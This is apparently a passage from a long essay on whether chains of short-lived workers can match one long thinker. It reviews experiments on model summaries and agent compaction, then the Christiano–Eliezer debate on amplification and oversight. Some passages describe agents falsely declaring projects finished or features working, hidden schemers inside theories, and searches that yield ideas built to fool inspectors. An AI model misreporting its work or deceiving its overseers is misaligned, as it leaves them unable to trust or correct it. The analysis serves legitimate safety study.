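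On the science questions, one of these larger models got 161 right in a relay and 159 without interruptions, but it solved some questions each way that it missed the other way. The relay performed about as well as uninterrupted work without faithfully emulating its line of thought, although two uninterrupted attempts would also differ somewhat by chance.

All of these relays were far shorter than a working year of ten-minute turns, which would contain 12,000 episodes. After further training, the small model could use up to 96,000 tokens, and it averaged 42,000 on AIME 2025, which is nine or ten episodes. The longest solutions took about 140,000 tokens, or 34 episodes.

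### Writing a summary instead

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, had models write a summary after each stretch of up to 4,000 tokens. The model then continues from only the problem and the latest summary, so each summary has to cover everything so far. To teach models to do this, they took 220,000 long solutions by a stronger model, cut them at the ends of sentences or paragraphs, and had another model summarise the work up to each cut. They then trained two versions of each of several models, one on the original solutions and one on the divided ones.

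A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters scored 44.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on divided solutions and 32.9% when trained on undivided ones. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 53.0% and 43.9%. Larger models gained less. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 63.5% to 68.2% on GPQA Diamond but fell from 96.2% to 95.8% on MATH500, which has easier mathematics problems. Episode length made no consistent difference. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% with episodes of 2,000 tokens and 39.3% with episodes of 6,000, both better than without interruptions.

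These results have the same weakness as Delethink's. Many models are first trained on windows of only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, so a long uninterrupted solution exceeds their usual range. Most of the relays were also very short. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 6,750 tokens per problem, or about two episodes. Even on AIME, the smallest model averaged only about five episodes.

One of their experiments more closely resembles asking untrained people to leave notes. They stopped a small model, trained only on uninterrupted solutions, every 4,000 tokens and had it continue from a summary. The summaries came from the model itself, another small model or a much larger one.

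| Arrangement | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 85.5% | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Summaries by the same model | 83.6% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Summaries by another small model | 83.0% | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Summaries by a model with 70 billion parameters | 84.1% | 26.7% | 31.9% |
| Trained on divided solutions | 88.1% | 29.4% | 35.5% |

Without training, seven of the nine relay scores were lower than the uninterrupted ones. The worst result was on the science questions, where the model using its own summaries did barely better than guessing among four options. The large model's summaries recovered almost two thirds of that loss, so much of the loss came from the notes rather than the interruptions. Training removed the loss entirely. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops the design further with reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Delethink uses.

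Writing a note that somebody can continue from is evidently a skill, even for strong models. When Kontonis and colleagues prepared their training examples, a second model judged only 28% of the first-draft summaries good enough. That rose to 92% after two rounds of grading and correction.

In one example, the task was to find the chance that two basketball teams are tied at three wins each after six games, if the home team wins 60% of the time. The first draft gave the goal, the 60% figure and the general method, but left out the formula for updating the probabilities after each game. The next worker would have had to derive the formula again, though a person reading the draft would probably have thought it was a reasonable summary.

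### The same words with and without their activations

Kontonis and colleagues trained models to stop after each block of reasoning, write a summary (a "memento") and continue. In their training examples, a block averaged 1,150 tokens and its memento 194. The software then deletes the block but keeps the memento's activations in the cache. The model computed those activations while the block was still in its context, so they can contain information that the memento's words do not, as if the reader of a note also received some of what the writer was thinking.

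Retraining a finished model usually makes it somewhat less accurate, whatever the new material is. The experimenters therefore compared each model with a control retrained on the same solutions without mementos.

| Model | AIME 2026, control | AIME 2026, mementos | GPQA Diamond, control | GPQA Diamond, mementos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 59.8% | 55.4% | 45.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
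| Phi-4 14B | 69.8% | 67.6% | 64.1% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.1% | 72.6% | 64.6% | 62.1% |

Most losses were between two and seven percentage points, and reinforcement learning brought the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model back up to 64.9% on AIME. The models had mainly become less consistent. With 64 attempts at each problem, the sets of problems solved by the models with mementos and by the original models overlapped by about 96%. A majority vote over two or three attempts matched the original model's accuracy on a single attempt.

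The experimenters then measured how much the model relies on information that is in the cache but not in the words of the mementos. They let the 8-billion-parameter model write each memento as before, but then discarded the cache and had the model reread the same text. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, a difference of between four and five problems out of 30.

In a second test, the experimenters hid a random five-digit passcode in a block of reasoning about something else. The memento's words had nothing to do with the passcode, but a small network given the memento's activations guessed each digit correctly 60–70% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy was still about 25% with the activations of the next memento, which the model wrote after the software had deleted the block. It was 10% with activations from before the passcode.

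A relay designed for text alone would probably lose less than the 15 points lost here. This model always had the activations during training, so it never had to put what they carried into words. The models in Delethink and *InftyThink* trained without those activations and were at least as accurate as their uninterrupted counterparts. The experiment therefore shows that a summary can look complete to its writer and still leave out something useful, but it doesn't show that the missing part can't be written down. A human relay is similar to discarding the activations, because people have no practice working without their own memory either.

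### Agents that resume half-finished work

Unlike competition problems, most long projects depend on information the worker finds along the way. An agent, meaning a model that can search the web, run programs and edit files, soon fills its context window with the results. Developers usually deal with this by compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction shortens the text by 90–99%, and a model might keep different things if it summarised the same history again.

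Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much an agent loses when it restarts from a summary, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models shorten the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed with the original instructions, the summary and the files as they were when the run stopped. It could take only as many further steps as the successful run had taken from that point.

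The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 46.0% with summaries by the worst. This is a much larger loss than in the mathematics experiments, but the limit on steps exaggerates it. More than 90% of the failed runs had used up their steps, and some would presumably have succeeded with a few more. An agent that solves a task three times in a row might also fail the fourth time even without an interruption.

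The effect of a later interruption depended on the kind of work. In tasks that involved searching the web for obscure facts, success fell from 52.9% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came at three quarters. The web keeps no record of what the agent has ruled out, so a later summary had to include more. In tasks that involved fixing faults in real software, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. By the later point, much of what the agent had learned was already in the code.

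Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the notes away. They also had the agent start again from the original code, with the same number of steps left.

| Point of interruption | Original code, no notes | Changed code, no notes | Changed code and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

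At the latest interruption, inheriting the changed code added 56 percentage points and the notes added another 14. At early interruptions, the notes added nothing. A programmer's relay can therefore work fairly well with poor notes, because the next worker can learn most of what has happened from the code. The donors with $100,000 are more like the web searcher. Until they choose a charity, they produce only findings and rejected options, all of which have to go into the notes.

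Different faults in the summaries led to different failures. When a summary left out something essential, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs that stopped early with a wrong result. The correct answer was already in 8% of the search summaries, but the agent still failed in 40% of those cases. A note that contains the answer can still be of little use if it doesn't indicate how well supported the answer is.

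The timing of a restart also affects how much is lost. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises systems that summarise at fixed intervals, because the cut often comes in the middle of a subtask and removes information the agent still needs. A relay that changes workers every ten minutes has the same fault. Kontonis and colleagues avoided it in their training examples by having a model rate every gap between sentences as a place to stop, with the lowest rating for gaps in the middle of a calculation. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent keeps its most recent steps word for word and summarises only the older ones, so a badly timed cut does less harm.

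Designers disagree about what belongs in the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) finds that most of the 29 sets of compaction instructions it surveys call for decisions and next steps. It proposes a filter that deletes entries containing only plans, decisions or interpretations and keeps those reporting something from the agent's tools or the previous summary. But one of Ought's players made the most progress when the notes named a definite next step. Both may be right, since a next step helps if the plan behind it is sound, but an unsupported plan can mislead everyone who follows it.

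*RECAP* (2026) trains agents on the principle that a good summary makes the agent behave as it would have with the full history, without choosing which kinds of content the summary should keep. This principle is close to the condition for faithful emulation, and developers can test it on a model by running the same agent with the history and with the summary.

### Projects too long for one window

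Some software projects take an agent hours or days and involve far more text than one context window can hold. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to engineers working in shifts who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the software around a model that starts each session and gives the model its files and tools.

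An online summary of the post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists what went wrong. Agents tried to build too much at once and ran out of context halfway through, which left the next session with broken code and no explanation. Later agents saw that much of the program existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. Ought's volunteers had similar trouble with inherited code that nobody had tested.

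ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes Anthropic's remedy, which begins with a separate agent that prepares the project for all the others. This agent sets up a list of the features the program needs, a file for recording progress, and a repository that stores successive versions of the code. Each later agent makes limited progress and leaves the code in working order. The agents also test the program by operating it in a web browser, as a user would.

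Very little of this is prose. An agent can see from the feature list what is still missing, even if the program looks finished. It can look up past changes in the repository and test whether a feature works instead of relying on an earlier agent's report. The progress file needs to include only what an agent can't learn from the code and the tests, such as why an earlier agent gave up on an approach. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, describes progress files for long scientific computing projects that contain the current state, the finished work, the known limitations, and the failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Because this is a vendor's description, it is weak evidence of how well such files work.

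Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model keep a directory of files between sessions and open them as needed, instead of reading them all at the start. These files work like Ought's pointers and have the same weakness, because the model has to identify a file as relevant before opening it.

We can't tell from these accounts how much the agents lose, because the projects don't fit into one window and so there is no uninterrupted run to compare them with. The answer may also change with every new model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its window. Engineers dealt with this by restarting it with a cleared window, so for that model the interruptions helped. They cite this as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date as models improve.

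### Why people would lose more

Models read much faster than people. Every worker in Delethink starts by reading up to 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and Aghajohari and colleagues note that a model does this quickly compared with writing. A person would need nearly 13 minutes to read 3,000 words, so the Delethink results are more relevant to human relays with day-long episodes than to those with ten-minute episodes.

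Models can also practise on a scale that people can't. Delethink's training had 1,000 rounds of 1,024 attempts, or about a million practice relays, whereas Ought's players averaged fewer than three turns each. The experiment in which an untrained model continued from summaries, and most of the scores fell, is therefore a better guide to how people would do. A team that practised together for some weeks would probably do better than the untrained model did, but nobody has measured how much.

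Delethink's model learned what to pass on from rewards for correct answers, but the original proposal was meant to avoid reward training by using exact imitation. The models in *InftyThink* learned by imitating examples instead. Developers could train imitators of people the same way, but they would first need many good notes written by people, and the relays with real people suggest that such notes are hard to get.

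The most important advantage is that a reasoning model does much of its thinking in text. Delethink can pass on the last 4,000 tokens of a model's reasoning because they are already written down, whereas a person may write only two lines in ten minutes of thinking. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that human reasoning may also work largely by carrying forward results that people have stated explicitly, and that models picked up the habit from human writing. But models learned from what people wrote down, which is poor evidence of what people thought and didn't write.

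The uninterrupted model is also a poor stand-in for the long thinker. Its training ends before it sees the problem, so anything it learns while working exists only in its context window and disappears at the end. When a relay performs as well as the uninterrupted model, the notes have replaced a few thousand tokens of recent text. None of these experiments tests whether notes can replace the skill a person gains from reading 300 charity reports.

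## If the chain reaches an answer, does anyone in it understand it?

A relay could avoid serious mistakes and produce a design for a new machine without any of its workers being able to explain why the design works, or what the machine would do once built. Someone who can test the machine safely might not mind. But the relay is supposed to be trustworthy because a decent person judges every step, and she can object only to what she understands. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about how people could supervise AI systems, expresses the same hope that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the justification will end at a point where a human fully understood why the answer is correct.

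### The Hessian-free challenge

Christiano had asked Eliezer to name something that systems like Christiano's could never do. Eliezer replied in a 2018 post with the example of the relay of one-day workers, who start with arithmetic and get as far as algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks, without just operating a machine that does the thinking for them.

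Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It helps to know how the slope of the error changes with each pair of weights, but for a network with a million weights, the full table of these changes (the Hessian) has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation works out only the table's effect on one direction of adjustment at a time, without writing out the table.

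The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever says in the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that James Martens invented Hessian-free optimisation in 2010 and trained a ten-layer network with it. Eliezer admitted that the method had gone out of use by 2018, but he wanted an example with no everyday metaphor. A second derivative is like acceleration, so someone without calculus can partly understand it. Eliezer knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation to such a person well enough for her to use it in a design. If one existed, he thought, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

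As Eliezer understood the plan, a realistic version would start with workers less intelligent than the average person. He wasn't sure that such people, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

He also doubted that more thinking always helps. A network that plays Go, for example, might play slightly better if it runs for longer, but only up to a point. After that, more running time just reinforces whatever answer it has reached, and nothing outside the network can correct it. Christiano agreed that his scheme can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has little time.

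*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, gives an argument for this optimism. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that anyone can do in 100 years what a person 20 IQ points above them does in one. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

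Nobody has measured any of these factors, and the last one could just as well be infinite. The argument is also about people who remember their earlier work for thousands of years. To apply it to one-day workers, we would have to assume notes can replace that memory, which is what the relay's defenders are trying to show.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Eliezer's deeper concern was what happens if the relay succeeds. He had asked Christiano what a large group of these workers would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the whole. Eliezer called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

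The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese, because no part of it does. Eliezer thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But if someone outside asks the room in Chinese what it would like for dinner, the man can't express his own taste in food.

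The man's taste corresponds to a worker's good intentions, which can influence only the decisions whose consequences she understands. If the relay as a whole understands something that she doesn't, her intentions have no effect on what the relay does with it. Eliezer added that it wouldn't help to let workers break the rules whenever they thought it right. A worker who doesn't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the relay is using it for good or evil, so she doesn't know when to break the rules.

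This is the problem with Zhu's human transistors, who follow rules blindly. Replacing kind workers with cruel ones would make no difference as long as they followed the same rules. The commenter who raised the wide-state objection argued that in less extreme cases too, where each worker faithfully does a small, well-defined job, safety depends on the plan for combining the jobs. The commenter thought showing that the plan is safe was as hard as making an AI safe in the first place.

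A chain can go wrong even when its workers understand some of what they are doing. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the owner of a video site wants more revenue, so one group of helpers suggests getting more views. A second group pursues views without knowing what they are for, and counts each one three times. A relay reduces this risk by letting every worker read the original question. A worker who knows that the owner wants revenue can see that triple-counting views doesn't earn any. But this helps only if she can tell whether her own step serves the owner's goal.

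Ordinary companies are a more hopeful comparison. A commenter called Eli pointed out that they do things no employee could do alone, and usually go only moderately wrong. He thought this was because the executives have a fairly good idea of the whole and rely on middle managers to notice if a department does something terrible. His explanation supports the relay only if somebody in it acts as an executive. A company also keeps the same executives for years, whereas a ten-minute worker would have to learn the whole business from a page or two.

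### Christiano's hope

Christiano thinks a system becomes harmful because something in it pushes towards harm, usually optimisation, meaning a search through many possibilities for whatever scores best on some measure. He therefore wants to start with weak workers who do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He doesn't claim that a system made of good parts must be good.

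This is a serious answer to the bureaucracy argument. If a thousand honest clerks add up a long column of figures, none of them understands the total, but we don't expect it to favour a fraud unless somebody falsifies the figures. Eliezer's argument shows that the workers couldn't stop a harmful process they didn't understand, but not that such a process would arise.

One commenter replied that of course something pushes people towards harm, since even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employer's. Christiano said that removing such pressures was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have done it. He listed three that he was struggling with:

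- deliberate optimisation by the workers to keep up with competitors
- selection among the ideas that spread through the group
- harmful plans that a worker sometimes forms, at random or in unusual situations

The second can arise in a relay without anyone intending it. Suppose condensers shorten the notes ten times. A sentence with a 90% chance of surviving each round has a 35% chance of surviving all ten, while a sentence with a 50% chance each round has about a 0.1% chance. After ten rounds, the notes consist mostly of sentences that condensers tend to keep. These will often be the important ones, but a sentence can also survive because it is striking, flatters the reader, or contains an instruction not to delete it.

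Christiano's substitute for flashes of insight is even riskier, because it is a brute-force search through possible ideas. If one idea in a million solves the problem, and one in 100,000 is bad but would fool the inspectors, a search through a million ideas will turn up, on average, one real solution and ten convincing fakes. The rarer the insight, the larger the share of ideas that pass inspection only because they fool the inspectors.

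Eliezer expected something similar if a process much smarter than the workers tried to win their approval. Christiano agreed that good workers could carry out a harmful search, and that his plan would fail if they did. To guard against this, he suggested putting far more work into inspecting ideas than into finding them. In the example, a better inspection would have to reject at least nine of the ten fakes for an idea that passed to be as likely real as fake.

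### Formal knowledge and theories nobody can explain

Christiano argues that workers can share any knowledge they can formalise, and that intuition is only a quicker route to the same conclusions. His argument applies quite well to the Hessian-free trick. Suppose the error is a² + 3ab + b², where a and b are weights. When both weights are 1, the slope is 5 for each. When a rises to 1.1, the slopes become 5.2 for a and 5.3 for b. Subtracting the old slopes from the new ones and dividing by the step of 0.1 gives 2 and 3, the first column of the Hessian.

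A worker who has the slopes needs only school arithmetic to do this, so the group could use the method even if no worker knew calculus. But the example also illustrates Eliezer's worry, because the worker who subtracts 5 from 5.3 doesn't know what she is helping to train or why anyone would want the column.

The workers may also end up relying on a theory that they can't put into formal steps. Suppose they test millions of formulas against old records and find one, with thousands of terms, that predicts very accurately which charities will fail, but no worker can say why it works. Christiano worries that such a theory might contain something that pursues its own goals and predicts well only until it has a chance to do damage.

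He argues that the workers could find out. To subvert the relay, the theory would have to think about how to do it, and that thinking would have parts. If the workers can divide up the job of understanding those thoughts, they can check each part of the theory for anything bad it is doing. He also thinks the checks would need only searches of the kind the theory runs internally, and that these would be easier than the search that found the theory. The checkers therefore wouldn't need an endless series of unexplained theories, each to check the one before.

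This is a good reply to the fear of a hidden schemer if workers can divide up the work of understanding its thoughts, but we don't know that they can, since the dispute is about which mental work people can divide. A theory can also do harm even if nothing in it thinks. The formula might predict that every charity with a foreign name will fail, because most of those in the old records did. Workers looking for a plot would find only a term with a large coefficient, and they would have to know what that term measured to see the problem.

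### A forecast of one to two years

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment. He couldn't run the Hessian-free example, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. But he thought he could get short-lived workers to do tasks that looked even harder to him, and he wanted Eliezer to predict what they would fail at. Rohin Shah also worried that some important tasks can't be divided, but he was optimistic that experiments could show whether this was true.

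In the comments, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn with moderate training to break a task like Eliezer's into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. If so, he was optimistic about having good demonstrations within one to two years, though they wouldn't be complete for hard tasks. Machines might do some of the work, or the experimenters might leave parts of it as stubs. Ordinary people would fill in each stub without dividing it, and the experimenters would work it out in detail only if somebody challenged it.

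The second method would take far less work. If every piece divides into ten and the division goes six levels deep, there are a million pieces at the bottom, but a sceptic who picks the most doubtful piece at each level needs to see only 60 pieces in total. The demonstration would convince her if she could never find a piece that people failed to divide. She wouldn't learn much about problems that arise only from how the pieces fit together, because she follows one line at a time.

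Two years later, another commenter asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano thought they hadn't, and said progress was reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped". The work had reached certain physics problems, which he thought were a step easier than inventing Hessian-free optimisation but raised basically the same difficulties. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, but accepted that others might draw different conclusions. He invited the commenter to check again in another year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

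The missed forecast is some evidence that the task is harder than Christiano thought, but ordinary problems with organising research could also have caused the delay. It is weaker evidence for Eliezer's claim that workers could succeed only by acting like transistors, because no experiment got far enough for anyone to check that claim.

### Zhu's condition

Zhu's position is between the other two. In the comments under Eliezer's post, he said he felt good about the relay as long as each worker can hold all the progress so far in her head. The next worker then understands what she is building on and can use her judgment on it. This is why he trusted workers who had a week but doubted those who had only ten minutes.

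If the knowledge is too much for any one person to hold, it exists only across the workers and their notes. Zhu compared the workers to ants and their collective thinking to a complicated ant colony. He argued that well-intentioned workers would then have two bad options. They could arrange themselves into a thinking machine without knowing how to make it safe, or they could recognise the danger and stop without solving the problem.

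Zhu's own guide, *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, doesn't resolve the difficulty. He writes that workers who don't know calculus could design a rocket because the knowledge would be in a shared memory, which they would serve like ants in a colony, but he adds that he is still somewhat confused about the details. He also lists as an open problem whether people can safely divide every task they care about without in effect building a machine out of human transistors.

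Zhu's condition is useful because the organisers can test it. At any stage of a relay, they could ask a worker who has just read the notes to explain the current plan, say what would make it fail, and predict how a change would affect it. If she can't, the knowledge may already be more than the workers can understand. The test takes time, but the organisers could give it to just one worker in a hundred.

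### A proof in 400 parts

All three positions look different when applied to an example. Suppose a relay writes a program to solve the Rubik's Cube, along with a 4,000-page proof that the program works from every starting position. No worker can hold the whole proof in her head, but each can check ten pages in a day. The organisers divide the pages among 400 workers, and each worker confirms that if everything proved on earlier pages is true, everything proved on her own pages is true too.

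Suppose none of the 400 workers makes a mistake. The first worker starts from accepted mathematics, so her results are true. The second worker's results are therefore true as well, and so on to the last page. The program then works, even though nobody understands why. At least one person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, which might take up only a page, because a perfect proof about the wrong puzzle would be useless.

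Correctness can pass from the parts to the whole because each worker's statement covers exactly what the next worker relies on, but good intentions don't pass along this way. Eliezer made a related point using a Rubik's Cube program. Checking that the program solves the cube is fairly easy, but checking that it does only that is much harder, because it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. The 400 workers could all be right about the proof without any of them discovering this, because the theorem doesn't cover phone signals.

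Christiano's hope depends on where the program came from. If decent people wrote it line by line, and each knew what her lines were for, nobody was trying to send signals, so there is little reason to expect any. Even Eliezer says that exact imitation of such people would avoid this problem. But if the workers found the program by searching through billions of candidates, or got it from a smarter machine, it may contain something they don't know about, and the proof would not reveal it.

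By Zhu's standard, the length of the proof matters less than how far somebody can shorten it. Suppose somebody can reduce the 4,000 pages to a 200-page account of how the program works. Those 100,000 words would take about seven hours to read as ordinary prose, and perhaps a few days as mathematics. A worker with a week could learn the account and would notice that one routine has nothing to do with cubes. If the proof consists of thousands of unrelated cases, nobody can write such an account. Workers could still trust the theorem, but nobody would be in a good position to notice the extra routine.

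### What a reader of every note could miss

A relay is in one respect easier to inspect than a person, because it has a dated note from every episode, while the long thinker can't show anyone most of what she thought in March. If a working year takes 12,000 workers and each writes 100 words, the notes total 1.2 million words, which one person could read in about 84 hours. An outsider could trace any conclusion back to its source, and workers might take more care if they knew someone would read their notes.

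But if the workers act as transistors, the reader sees entries such as "square 4,012 was 0, now 1". She can confirm that every entry follows the rules, but after 84 hours she may still have no idea what the relay is working on. Readable notes therefore help only if the writers understood the work and wrote down their reasons.

Even when every note is clear and honest, the steps can combine to cause harm. Suppose the donors decide on malaria nets. One worker recommends ordering them all from a single factory because that is cheapest. Another suggests telling local shops that free nets are coming, so that they don't waste money on stock. A third advises delaying the order until next year to get a tax refund. Each note is sensible, but together they leave a district without nets for a whole malaria season. A reader who checks the notes one at a time will find none of them harmful. To see the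 harm, she has to consider all three together and imagine what happens in the district.

The notes can also leave out the real reason for a decision. A worker may honestly write that she chose a charity for its low costs, when the confident tone of its report persuaded her. The reader would check the costs and find them correct. If many copies of one person share a weakness for a confident tone, the relay could drift towards charities with confident reports without any note mentioning tone.

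The reader's own judgment may fail too. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* says a process could lead someone to almost any conclusion through steps she approves of, even without any intent to manipulate her. Zhu calls this problem potentially severe but doesn't think it rules out the plan, because a very capable human assistant might do the same, and a more rational reader can be led to fewer conclusions this way. The second reason is weaker if the reader had the same schooling as the workers, because the steps that persuaded them are likely to persuade her.

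Eliezer objects more generally to checking thoughts one at a time. Much of what makes people intelligent never appears in words, such as the feel for Go that a player gets from playing, so a record of verbal reasoning leaves out some of the thinking that matters. He also argues that someone who knew which properties of single steps add up to a safe and intelligent whole could build a safe machine directly, without the relay. Christiano agrees with part of this, but replies that a machine built that way might be very inefficient, since one could know which steps are safe without knowing which are effective. For example, the donors can recognise a harmless suggestion long before they can recognise a good one.
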